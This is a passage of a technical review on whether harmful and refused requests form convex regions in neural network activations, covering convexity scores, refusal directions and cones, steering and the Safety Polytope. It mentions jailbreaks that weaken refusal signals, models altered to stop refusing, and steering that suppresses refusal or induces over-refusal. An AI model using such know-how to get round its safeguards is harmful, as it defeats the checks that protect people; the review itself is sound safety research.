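Both scores use the labels that the network itself assigns. Some of the networks had only been pretrained and had never learned these labels, so Tětková and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer and left everything else unchanged.

The Euclidean score for one class at one layer works as follows.

1. Pick two inputs that the network puts in the class, and record their activations at that layer.
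2. Place ten evenly spaced points on the straight segment between the two activations.
3. Feed each point to the remaining layers and note which label comes out.
4. Compute the share of the ten points that keep the class label, and average this share over many pairs.

The graph score uses only the activations of real inputs.

1. Treat each activation as a node, and connect it to its ten nearest neighbours.
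2. Pick two nodes with the same label, and find the shortest path between them along the connections.
3. Compute the share of nodes on the path, leaving out the two ends, that have the same label. Direct neighbours score 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.
4. Average over many pairs.

The graph score estimates geodesic convexity. If a path between two harmful requests passes through five nodes and one of them is permissible, the pair scores 0.8. Connecting each node to 3, 5 or 20 neighbours instead of 10 made little difference.

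The Euclidean score averages over points, so it can be high even when no segment stays entirely inside the region. If every segment loses the label at one of its ten points, the score is still 90%.

### When the two scores disagree

Suppose a network labels everything above the horizontal axis as harmful. Poisoning requests cluster around (−10, 2), an equal number of fraud requests cluster around (10, 2), and permissible requests lie along y = −1 from below one cluster to below the other. Every straight line between two harmful requests stays above the axis, so the Euclidean score is 100%. But any chain of neighbours from one cluster to the other passes through the permissible requests. Pairs within a cluster score about 100% and pairs across clusters score about 0%, so the graph score is about 50%. If half of the requests are harmful, random labels would also score about 50%.

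The graph score can also be high while the Euclidean score is low, as when the harmful region is a thin strip along the banana-shaped curve.

Tětková and colleagues found the first kind of disagreement in real networks. In the last layer of a pretrained network for blood cell images, the Euclidean score was 100% and the graph score was 78.4%. Fine-tuning it to recognise the cell types raised the graph score to 98.9%. Across all classes in the study, the two scores correlated at 0.57.

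### Results in five domains

The study covered five kinds of data and used a different network for each. The last column, from the supplement to the journal version, gives the share of the variation between classes in later recognition explained by a straight-line fit on graph convexity.

| Data | Network | Labels | Graph score with random labels | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 objects | 0.1% | 7% |
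| Wrist movements | ResNet | 4 levels of activity | 25% | 69% |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 spoken digits | 9% | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 topics | 5% | 12% |
| Microscope images | I-JEPA | 8 types of blood cell | 13% | 18% |

In every domain, scores for the real labels were well above those for random labels, which is good evidence that the graph regions are far from random. Fine-tuning generally raised the scores further.

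Random labels are a poor baseline for the Euclidean score because the network labels the points between two activations, and points near either end tend to share that end's label just by being close to it. An untrained network would be a better baseline, though it might also score highly. Janiak and colleagues found that the output of untrained language models changes almost evenly along the line between two activations. If such a network is nearly an affine map, a linear classifier on top of it will have nearly convex regions at every layer.

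Of the five datasets, the newsgroup posts are the most like requests to a chatbot. They were tested on RoBERTa, a small language model that fills in missing words. A linear classifier on the pretrained version identified the topic of 60% of posts, and fine-tuning raised this to about 69%. In the pretrained version, the Euclidean score rose steeply in the second half of the network while the graph score hardly changed, and topics that scored high on one did not tend to score high on the other. Tětková and colleagues suggest that each topic's region was in disconnected pieces. After fine-tuning, some paths between posts on the same topic still ran through closely related topics. Harmful and permissible questions about the same drug might be mixed in the same way.

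Convexity before fine-tuning also predicted how well the network would later recognise each class, but only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, so each explains only 5% or 6% of the variation. In the supplement, Tětková and colleagues report a correlation of 0.265 over the 1,000 classes of photographs. A fit to all five domains together explains 27% of the variation, but part of that probably reflects differences between the domains, since the number of classes affects the scores. The 69% for wrist movements is based on four classes. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university announcement of the journal version, Jensen (2025) quotes the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, as suggesting that convexity "might be a useful indicator" of what a model can learn, although it is a weak indicator for any single class.

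### Convexity and human judgements of similarity

The labels came from the networks, so high scores do not show that the regions match the categories people use. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) computed the graph score for 27 object categories defined by people. It compared the score with an odd-one-out task, in which people had picked the least similar of three images. A network's odd one out was the image left after pairing the two whose activations had the highest cosine similarity. Random guesses would match people's choices a third of the time, and people agree with each other 67% of the time.

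Dorszewski and colleagues tested six vision networks, each before and after fine-tuning. In the first half of the layers, graph convexity and agreement with people rose together. In the late layers of the fine-tuned networks, the two were strongly negatively correlated. Fine-tuning raised the last layer's graph convexity in all six networks, by 10 to 52 percentage points, but agreement with people changed by anywhere from −7 to +10 points. Training a language model to refuse might likewise make its refused region more convex without making it group harms as people do.

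They also trained an affine map to bring the activations closer to human judgements of similarity. In the last layer of the pretrained networks, the map raised agreement with those judgements by about 14 points and the graph score by about 3. Since an invertible affine map leaves ordinary convexity unchanged, the 3-point gain must come from changes in the distances that determine which activations are neighbours and which paths are shortest.

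### Why the last layer is always convex

The Euclidean score of 100% in the blood-cell network was inevitable. The last step of such a classifier computes a linear score for each class k from the final activation z,

a_k(z) = w_k · z + b_k,

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_j). The denominator is the same for every class and the exponential function is increasing, so the most probable class is the one with the highest score.

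Suppose that two activations x and y both get label k. Then a_k(x) > a_j(x) and a_k(y) > a_j(y) for every rival class j. Because the scores are linear, at any point between x and y

a_k(tx + (1 − t)y) = t a_k(x) + (1 − t) a_k(y) > t a_j(x) + (1 − t) a_j(y) = a_j(tx + (1 − t)y).

Class k therefore has the highest logit at every point on the segment. The proof holds for any weights, including random ones, so a perfect Euclidean score in the last layer confirms that the code works but is not evidence of what the network has learned.

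The layers just before the last may also score highly for this reason, since little nonlinear processing remains after them. In the pretrained network for wrist movements, the Euclidean score rose from about 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last, and some of that rise was inevitable. The theorem does not constrain the graph score. It also does not apply to true classes, because a classifier that makes mistakes can have members of one class scattered among those of another.

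### One cell per token, several cells per refusal

A language model ends with the same kind of classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe the result as a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, in which each token has a centre and a weight. If token j has the vector γ_j and the bias b_j, its centre is γ_j/2 and its weight is b_j + ‖γ_j‖²/4. The squared distance from z to the centre, minus the weight, works out as

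‖z‖² − γ_j · z − b_j,

which is lowest for the token with the highest score. This is the rule that subtracts a weight from the squared distance, which moved the boundary between foxes and dogs but kept it flat. Every token's cell is therefore a convex polytope.

There is a complication, because the model normalises the final activation before it computes the scores. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation x by the root mean square of its entries, s(x), and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If G is the diagonal matrix of these factors, token j beats token k when

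(γ_j − γ_k) · Gx / s(x) > b_k − b_j.

According to Ma and Wolfinger, most current models have no biases, so the right-hand side is zero. Since s(x) is positive, it drops out, leaving a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Each token's cell before normalisation is therefore a convex cone, so multiplying an activation by a positive number never changes the next token.

With biases, s(x) no longer cancels, and the cells may not be convex. Suppose there are two dimensions and two tokens, with γ_j − γ_k = (1, 0), a bias of 1.2 in favour of j, and learned factors of 1. At (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), s(x) is 1 and token j scores 0.2 higher than k. At their midpoint, (−1, 0), s(x) is about 0.71 and j scores about 0.2 lower than k. LayerNorm can cause the same problem because it usually adds a learned vector after rescaling, which acts as a bias on each token.

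Even where every cell is convex, the region for refusal may not be, because it is a union of cells, one for each token that can begin a refusal. Suppose that "I" has the vector (2, 0), "Sorry" has (−2, 0) and "Sure" has (0, 1). At (2, 1) the model writes "I", and at (−2, 1) it writes "Sorry", but at the midpoint, (0, 1), it writes "Sure". The union of the "I" and "Sorry" cells is therefore not convex. The first token is also an unreliable label, since "I" can begin "I can't help with that" or "I'd be happy to help".

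A linear program can check Ma and Wolfinger's condition for whether a hyperplane separates two groups of cells. The condition requires a gap between the groups, so no two groups can meet it in a model without biases, where all the cells touch at the origin. Dropping the gap requirement would let some groups meet the condition. But the cells of the tokens that open refusals and the cells of all other tokens together fill the whole space, so a hyperplane separates them only if it is the entire boundary between them.

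Ma and Wolfinger used a linear probe to tell groups of words apart, representing each word's cell as a single point. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the probe misclassified 11% of words when separating animals from plants and 18% when separating events from kinds of cognition. With shuffled labels, it did no better than chance. Because they reduced each cell to a point, these results are not evidence about the shape of the unions of cells, and they did not test refusals.

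### A direct test on harmful requests

Two searches of a preprint archive found no study that runs either score on harmful and permissible requests, though one may exist. The closest match is Sophie Zhao's *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026). Zhao collected short sentences that express seven states of mind, from "Collapse" to "Unity", and computed a version of the graph score on their representations in four sentence-embedding models. With 30 neighbours per sentence, 78% to 97% of the average path stayed within one state. As defined, this score counts the two ends of each path, which always have the right label, so it is higher than Tětková and colleagues' score would be. Zhao also chose the states and assigned the labels, and embedding models do not answer requests.

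A test on harmfulness would first need labels. The graph score works with any labels, because each node is a real request that someone can judge. The Euclidean score also needs labels for points that don't correspond to any text, so annotators can't judge them. Refusal is the easiest label to get for these points, because researchers can run the remaining layers from the point, let the model write a reply, and check whether it declines. For harmfulness, they could train a linear probe on human labels at a late layer and compute the score at earlier layers. The score would always be 100% at the probe's own layer, because a linear probe divides that layer's space into convex regions.

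Measured convexity can also depend on whose labels the researchers use. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes texts by 483 concepts, such as mentions of weapons, and models how each annotator weighs and combines them. A majority vote can produce a non-convex harmful region even when each annotator's region is convex, with a flat boundary. Suppose one annotator calls a request harmful if its poisoning score exceeds 4, another if its fraud score exceeds 4, and a third if the two scores add up to more than 5. Requests with poisoning and fraud scores of (6, 0) and (0, 6) each get two votes out of three, but their midpoint, (3, 3), gets only one, so the majority's harmful region is not convex.

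Pairs that combine different kinds of harm are more informative, because two poisoning requests may have a harmful midpoint merely because they are so alike. The data should also include permissible requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a toxicology student's questions. Otherwise the graph score can be high simply because the data contain no permissible requests that could fall on the paths between harmful ones. Researchers should report the harmful and permissible regions separately, because an average could hide that only one is convex.

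With two equally common labels, random labelling gives a graph score of about 50%, much higher than with 20 topics. Tětková and colleagues correct for this in one experiment by rescaling a score s with baseline b to (s − b)/(1 − b). The blood-cell network's score of 78.4% becomes 75% with eight classes but would become 57% with two. Random labels are also too easy to beat, because neighbouring requests often share a topic and any labelling that keeps topics whole will therefore score well. A stricter control would randomly assign whole topics to the two labels many times and check whether the real harm labels score higher.

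The test should cover every layer but give little weight to the last few. This takes a lot of computation if each label requires a written reply. With 5,000 pairs, the number used for the blood cells, and ten points per pair, the harmful region alone would need 50,000 replies per layer, or 1.6 million for a model with 32 layers. Ten points may still be too few, since a narrow permissible strip could fall between two of them, and Janiak and colleagues used 50.

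### Whether the model ever reaches the points in between

If researchers replace only the last token's activation in a poisoning request with the midpoint between two prompts' activations, later layers can still attend to the word "poison" earlier in the request. A refusal might then be due to the earlier tokens rather than to the midpoint itself. This problem arose in Janiak and colleagues' larger test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, where the first passage's earlier tokens stayed in place, but not in their illustrative examples, where the two prompts differed only in their last token.

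Researchers could run each pair twice, once inside each prompt, to see how much the surrounding tokens matter. Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens removes the surrounding tokens' influence from the chosen layer onwards by making the last token attend only to itself, so the activation alone determines the next token. But the modified model's next token may not show whether the unmodified model would refuse.

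The points between two activations may also be unlike any activation the model produces. Janiak and colleagues argue that real activations lie close to a sphere, and that in a space with so many dimensions most points between two of them stay close to it. Whether the points stay close depends on the angle between the two activations. If two activations of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their midpoint is 95% as long as they are. If they are at right angles, as random vectors in such a space nearly are, their midpoint is only 71% as long. In the last layer of a model without biases, length does not affect the next token. In earlier layers it can, because each layer adds its result to the activation, and the same addition changes a short vector's direction more than a long one's.

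A simple check is whether the midpoints are similar in length to the activations from real requests, and about as close to the nearest real activations. Another is to repeat the test on two wordings of the same poisoning request. If the model refuses both but answers at the midpoint, the cause is more likely to be the artificial activation than a permissible region between the two wordings.

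## Harmfulness and refusal as directions: one, several, or a cone

Most research on how models represent harm has looked for directions rather than regions. Some studies find that one direction is enough, while others find dozens of directions or cones of them. Directions are only indirect evidence about regions, and a single flat boundary could produce most of these findings, even though they seem to imply different shapes.

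### One direction for safe and unsafe requests

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. According to Joad and colleagues' summary, amplifying the direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it reduces refusals of harmful ones. Other researchers often assumed that the same direction measured harmfulness.

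Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, make a similar claim about safe and unsafe text. They tested eight small models. Four generate text and have up to 3 billion parameters, and four are encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't write replies. For each kind of text, they took 250 safe and 250 unsafe examples and computed a direction at every layer:

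w ∝ S⁻¹(μ_unsafe − μ_safe),

where S measures how much the activations scatter within each class. This is the difference in means, adjusted to give less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot. They picked the layer where w best separated 100 further examples, trained a linear probe there, and tested it on the remaining data. The table gives F1 scores, out of a maximum of 1, for their largest model, Llama 3.2 3B.

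| Kind of text | F1 |
|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 |
| Law | 0.98 |
| Education | 0.93 |
| Attempts to override a system's instructions | 0.88 |
| Social media, three kinds | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.75 |

In a separate test on 16 languages, the same model scored between 0.75 for Arabic and 0.84 for German.

Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each domain and language, so the "single direction" in the title means one per setting. The directions for finance and law, for example, may differ. They concede that a single direction captures implicit toxicity poorly and suggest looking for nonlinear structure there in future work.

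Their evidence that models use these directions is weak. They moved the activations of unsafe examples along the direction, and nearly all of them became "safe". But that label came from the same probe that defined the direction, not from the model's output. The probe's score is w · x + b, and moving x a distance α against w lowers the score by α‖w‖. A large enough α therefore flips the probe's label for every example, whether or not the model uses the direction. Random directions had almost no effect because they are nearly perpendicular to w.

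Llorente-Saguer ran a more informative test of whether any harm signal remains after the harm direction is removed from the activations. In four instruction-tuned models, a new direction fitted after the removal had an average AUROC of only 0.598, close to chance. One direction therefore held most of the harm signal that a linear method could find. This result applies to activations pooled by taking the maximum over all tokens. The direction found at the last token was quite different and also detected harm well.

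Training can also rotate the direction. The angle between the base and instruction-tuned models' directions was 17 to 39 degrees in three model families and 73 degrees in Gemma 3. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base Gemma 3 direction detected only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the tuned model, while a newly fitted direction detected 75.1%.

### Harmfulness without refusal

Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the models that other people had altered to stop them from refusing. The altered models' AUROC for harm was within 0.003 of the originals', so they still represent a request as harmful even though they don't refuse it.

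Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's words and a refusal signal at the last token of the whole prompt. They told the two signals apart by checking where two kinds of mistakes fell, harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions from these positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. *HARC* (2026) extracts its harmfulness and refusal directions from the same two positions.

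Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so the two could have the same effect even though their angles differ. Zhao and colleagues separated their effects by asking whether making a cake could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas the answer would have stayed "No" if that direction only triggered words of refusal.

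The refusal direction had the opposite effect on a request about making a bomb, changing the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". A direction that made requests seem more harmful would not have changed the answer.

The test provides less evidence about what refusal is. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction makes the model more likely to produce words that express refusal. They left open whether models also represent the idea of declining.

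Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) used much finer categories. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe's weights give a direction, so they had 55 per layer.

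They then measured how many dimensions the 55 directions really need. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes in order of importance, each with a singular value σ that measures how much of the directions lies along it. The effective rank is the smallest number of axes, m, for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

It was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the directions all have the same length, they typically lie within about 13 degrees of a common axis.

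Shah and colleagues combined their 55 probes into one detector that flags a text if any probe fires, so its harmful region is a union of 55 half-spaces, which is usually not convex. But if all 55 boundaries were exactly parallel and faced the same way, the union would be a single half-space, because the half-space with the lowest threshold would contain all the others.

Harm alone may not explain the common axis. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts, and the harmless examples were ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Any general difference in style between Alpaca and the harmful dataset would appear in all 55 directions. If that difference were ten times as large as the differences between kinds of harm, the directions would be nearly parallel even if the model represented each kind of harm separately.

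Other results from the same study support this suspicion. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same sources but 65% on new datasets. The weapons probe scored the word "the" at 0.94 and "Halifax" at 0.93, and the data-theft probe ranked nearly the same words highest. The common axis does affect behaviour, though. Moving activations away from it raised the share of safe responses to a set of harmful prompts from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss of performance on other tasks.

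Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still accurate, whereas Llorente-Saguer found little signal after the same step. Sample size may explain the difference. Shah and colleagues used only twenty prompts per probe, which can be separated into two classes in many other ways in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a 10% test set is only about two prompts.

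*harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, an exploratory report on the open model OLMo, found instead that kinds of harm share a structured space but do not converge on a single direction. It also warns that a high AUROC on data similar to the training data is often misleading, because probes can rely on superficial cues.

### Several directions from one cloud of points

Researchers can find several directions even when the harmful region is convex. *SOM Directions Are Better than One* (AAAI 2026) uses a self-organising map, which spreads a set of representative points over the activations of harmful prompts. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each point gives several refusal directions.

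Suppose that harmful activations fill a disc of radius 3 centred on (10, 0), and that the harmless average is at (0, 0). The directions from the harmless average to the top and bottom of the disc, (10, 3) and (10, −3), are about 33 degrees apart, even though the disc is convex. The angle shows that the harmful activations are spread out, but not whether there is a gap or a harmless patch among them.

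### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on the model rather than by averaging prompts. They counted a direction as controlling refusal if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it affected refusals of harmful requests but not replies to harmless ones.

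They then looked for whole sets of such directions. A concept cone with N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N contains every non-zero sum

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

Negative weights are excluded because they could make a direction work against refusal. The cone is convex by definition, not as an experimental result. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone and found that directions throughout the cone control refusal.

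They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found cones of up to five dimensions in all of them. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, though this decline was slower in larger Qwen models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, dimensions beyond the fourth brought no further benefit.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. If r · v = 0, removing v from an activation x leaves its component along r unchanged:

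r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x.

This holds only at the layer where a direction is removed. Later layers are nonlinear, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in those layers.

They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one was less effective than those before. This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are. Changing a prompt's text could also weaken one of these directions, so at least that one varies with real input.

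*From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports finding no valid direction or cone for toxicity. This fits the low probe scores for implicit hate speech, but the search method could have missed a direction or cone that exists.

### A cone of directions is not a region of activations

A concept cone is a set of directions in which researchers can push an activation to change what the model does, while the harmful region is the set of activations that count as harmful. The cone can have many dimensions even if the region's boundary is a single hyperplane.

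Suppose a model refuses whenever w · x > c, where w is a unit vector. Adding αr to an activation raises its score by α(w · r). Every direction r with a positive w · r therefore leads to refusal eventually, and an activation that the model would normally answer crosses the boundary at the strength

α = (c − w · x) / (w · r).

In five dimensions, let w = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5 be the direction perpendicular to a flat refusal boundary. The five coordinate axes are perpendicular to one another, and each has a dot product of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with w. Moving far enough along any of them, or along any non-negative combination of them, leads to refusal, so one flat boundary produces a five-dimensional cone of refusal directions. Reaching the boundary along an axis requires a move about 2.2 times as long as along w.

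Among N perpendicular directions, the smallest dot product with w can be at most 1/√N. The edges of a cone therefore become less effective as it gains dimensions, which matches what Wollschläger and colleagues observed. They also note that a large enough push makes any model's output break down. This limit on the size of the push would cap the number of dimensions in a usable cone even if the boundary were flat.

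A non-convex region can have the same cone as a convex one. Suppose an activation starts at (0, 0). If the model refuses when x + y exceeds 3, the refusal region is a half-plane, which is convex. If it refuses when either x or y exceeds 3, the region is non-convex. The table shows how far the activation must move in each direction to reach the boundary under each rule.

| Direction | Sum rule | Separate limits |
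|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71) | 2.1 | 4.2 |

Under both rules, every direction in the upper-right quarter of the plane leads to refusal. Both rules are also compatible with several independent mechanisms, since the model might add their outputs together or each one might trigger refusal on its own.

The last row suggests a way to test convexity with directions that researchers already have. If x + s₁r₁ and x + s₂r₂ are both just inside the refused region and the region is convex, their midpoint,

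x + ½(s₁r₁ + s₂r₂),

must also be refused. If the model answers there, the refused region at that layer is not convex, at least with the rest of that prompt held fixed. The test needs the strength at which each direction starts to work, which a success rate at one fixed strength does not give.

### Eleven kinds of refusal, one trade-off

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues divided refusals into eleven categories, using prompts from four existing datasets. Some prompts concerned crime, hate speech or other safety issues. Others were incomplete or unanswerable, asked for abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person. One category came from a dataset designed to provoke over-refusal.

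In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between the eleven directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise doesn't explain this range, since two directions computed from different prompts in the same category typically had a similarity of 0.95 or more. Four of the safety directions, including those for crime and hate speech, had pairwise similarities of at least 0.81, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are fairly consistent across kinds of harm. The low values mostly came from comparing safety refusals with refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests.

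Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction and measured how often each model refused prompts it should refuse and how often it refused harmless ones. On Gemma at full strength, every direction pushed both rates above 90%. We can learn little from these figures alone, because any steering that makes a model refuse almost everything gives the same result. In an appendix, Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions can still be told apart at moderate strength, where safety directions raise both rates faster.

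A fairer comparison uses strengths at which the directions cause about the same amount of over-refusal. These are the figures for five directions in Gemma.

| Direction | Strength | Refusal of prompts it should refuse | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Over-refusal dataset | 30 | 95% | 65% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
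| Unsupported requests | 60 | 95% | 69% |

The directions for unsupported requests and for the over-refusal dataset have a cosine similarity of 0.10, but they lead to nearly the same trade-off when one is applied at twice the strength of the other.

A flat boundary would produce this pattern. If the model refuses whenever w · x > c, adding αr to x raises every prompt's score, w · x, by the same amount, α(w · r). Prompts therefore cross the boundary in the same order for every direction with a positive w · r, so these directions all give exactly the same trade-off and differ only in the strength α they need.

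If each direction has its own limit, the order in which the model starts refusing prompts can depend on the direction of steering. Suppose a harmless prompt is at (2, 0), a harmful one is at (0, 2), and the model refuses if either coordinate exceeds 3. Steering along the first axis makes the model refuse the harmless prompt first, while steering along the second makes it refuse the harmful prompt first. The shared trade-off is therefore some evidence that the refusal boundary is flat in the part of the space that the steering reached.

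The evidence is limited because, at the lowest steering strength, the model already refused 89% to 97% of the prompts it should refuse, which left little room for the directions to differ. The paper also reports that the rates of correct refusal and over-refusal both start at 50% without steering, but over-refusal was only 20% to 29% at the lowest strength, so the two sets of figures may come from different prompts. In another model, Qwen 7B, steering along the direction for incomplete requests failed, leaving both rates close to 50%.

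The direction for over-refusals also differs from the main refusal direction. Joad and colleagues found the direction that separates harmless prompts the model refused from harmless prompts it answered. It had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the direction that separates refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Both directions could still cross the same flat boundary at different angles.

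The eleven directions differed most clearly in how they made the model refuse. On 25 harmful prompts, steering Gemma along the direction for treating the model as a person made it cite its limitations in every refusal. The direction for help with crimes led to refusals on safety grounds 88% of the time. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where most directions led mainly to safety refusals.

These differences in style could have come from the prompts' topics. Joad and colleagues found that every category covered many topics, and rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites in the opposite direction raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two others had no effect. Only the first result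 is large enough to be convincing with 50 prompts.

To explain why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break activations into features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal. In layer 20 of Gemma, 893 features were on all eleven lists, which they interpret as a shared core of refusal. But the lists contained only about 1,170 different features between them, so a large overlap was unavoidable. Their steering results support a shared core better, since directions built from only ten features per category also raised both refusal and over-refusal.

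### Changing how a model refuses

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied the wording of refusals in Gemma 2 9B using harmful requests, neutral questions, and self-reference prompts such as "What is your system prompt?", which the model also refuses. The direction separating harmful requests from neutral questions was about 75 degrees from the direction separating self-reference prompts from neutral questions. They fitted both directions with only ten prompts per category, and acknowledge that perfect separation means nothing with so few prompts.

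They then added a harmfulness direction, computed as a difference in means, to the activations for self-reference prompts. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength gave between 1.13 and 2.16. When asked for its safety guidelines, the steered model replied that it would not assist in "any illegal or harmful activities". So an activation's position within the refused region affects the content of the refusal.

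Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a smaller effect, raising the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe the two effects as differing roughly tenfold, but the increases are 7.8 and 2.5, a ratio of about three. The increases were also measured with different word lists and only ten prompts each, so the asymmetry may not be meaningful.

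One of their measurements seems to suggest that the refused region is not convex. On an axis fitted to separate harmful requests from self-reference prompts, harmful requests averaged 81, self-reference prompts −78, and neutral questions 3. The neutral questions, which the model answers, therefore lie between two kinds of request that it refuses.

However, this is only one axis. In a two-dimensional example, neutral questions could be at (0, 0), harmful requests at (3, 4) and self-reference prompts at (−3, 4). The directions from the neutral questions to the two refused groups would have a cosine similarity of 0.28, close to the 0.25 that Khindkar and Povarova measured. On the horizontal axis, the neutral questions are halfway between the refused groups. But the line y = 2 separates the neutral questions from both refused groups, and the midpoint of those two groups, (0, 4), is on the refused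 side.

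## The safe region as a polytope

Studies of directions don't locate the boundary of the safe region. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) fits one explicitly. Its method, the Safety Polytope, represents safety as a polytope, flags activations outside it, and moves them inside while the model is writing. The method assumes that the safe side is convex, but good results don't confirm that assumption, mainly because the polytope is not in activation space.

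### From limits on costs to half-spaces

The argument for a polytope starts from constrained decision processes. These are mathematical models of an agent that takes a series of actions and has to keep certain costs within limits. For a language model, each token is an action. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy. If J_j(π) is the average total cost of type j under policy π, and ξ_j is the limit on that cost, then π is safe when

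J_j(π) ≤ ξ_j for every j.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that the safe policies form a convex set. Suppose the limit on average cost is 3, and policies A and B have average costs of 1 and 3. An agent that picks A or B by coin toss has an average cost of 2, so it is safe too. If each cost is a weighted sum of features, each limit defines a half-space in the space of average feature values, and the safe policies are the ones in the intersection of these half-spaces. The method therefore works even when the limits are unknown. It takes several demonstrations known to be safe and treats everything in the convex hull of their average feature values as safe.

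Chen and colleagues treat single activations the same way, but the proof does not cover them. The activation halfway between two safe activations is a third state, not a random choice between the two, so its cost is sure to be the average of theirs only if cost is a linear function of the features. The method therefore assumes that the safe region is convex for activations. Limits on averages can also hide individual failures, since a policy that helps with one poisoning in a thousand may stay within its limit.

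### Fitting the facets

The method has two trainable parts, an encoder and a set of flat boundaries called facets.

1. The encoder turns an activation h into 16,384 features, z = ReLU(Wh + b). A penalty on the size of the features encourages most of them to be zero.
2. Each facet k has a list of weights φ_k and a limit ξ_k, which give a violation score v_k = φ_k · z − ξ_k.
3. The activation counts as safe if v_k ≤ 0 for all K facets.

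The third step makes the safe region an intersection of K half-spaces, like the set of requests that break no rule.

Training needs examples labelled safe or unsafe. It pushes safe examples inside every facet by a margin m, and unsafe ones outside at least one facet by the same margin. In outline, the penalties are

- for a safe example, the sum of ReLU(m + v_k) over all facets;
- for an unsafe example, ReLU(m − v_k) for the facet with the highest v_k.

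Another term spreads the unsafe examples across the facets. Chen and colleagues found that different facets came to specialise in different kinds of harm.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reran the method as a baseline for its own. In that setup, a classifier labels each response, and every token position in the response gets that label. "Safe" therefore means that the model is not writing something harmful, so a cake recipe and a refusal to help with a poisoning both count as safe. The polytope is a region of harmless replies, not of permissible requests.

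Their figures also show that most of the method's parameters are in the encoder. For Qwen2 1.5B, whose activations have 1,536 entries, the encoder and facets have 25.7 million parameters in total. The thirty facets account for about half a million of these.

### Moving an activation back inside

When an activation h violates a facet, the method looks for the closest activation h* that satisfies all of them:

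minimise ‖h* − h‖₁ subject to φ_k · ReLU(Wh* + b) ≤ ξ_k for every k.

The distance here is the L1 distance, also called city-block distance in the theory of conceptual spaces. More than one point in the safe region can be closest to an activation. For example, if the safe region is x + y ≤ 2 and the activation is at (2, 2), then (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are all closest points, at an L1 distance of 2. Under Euclidean distance, (1, 1) would be the only closest point.

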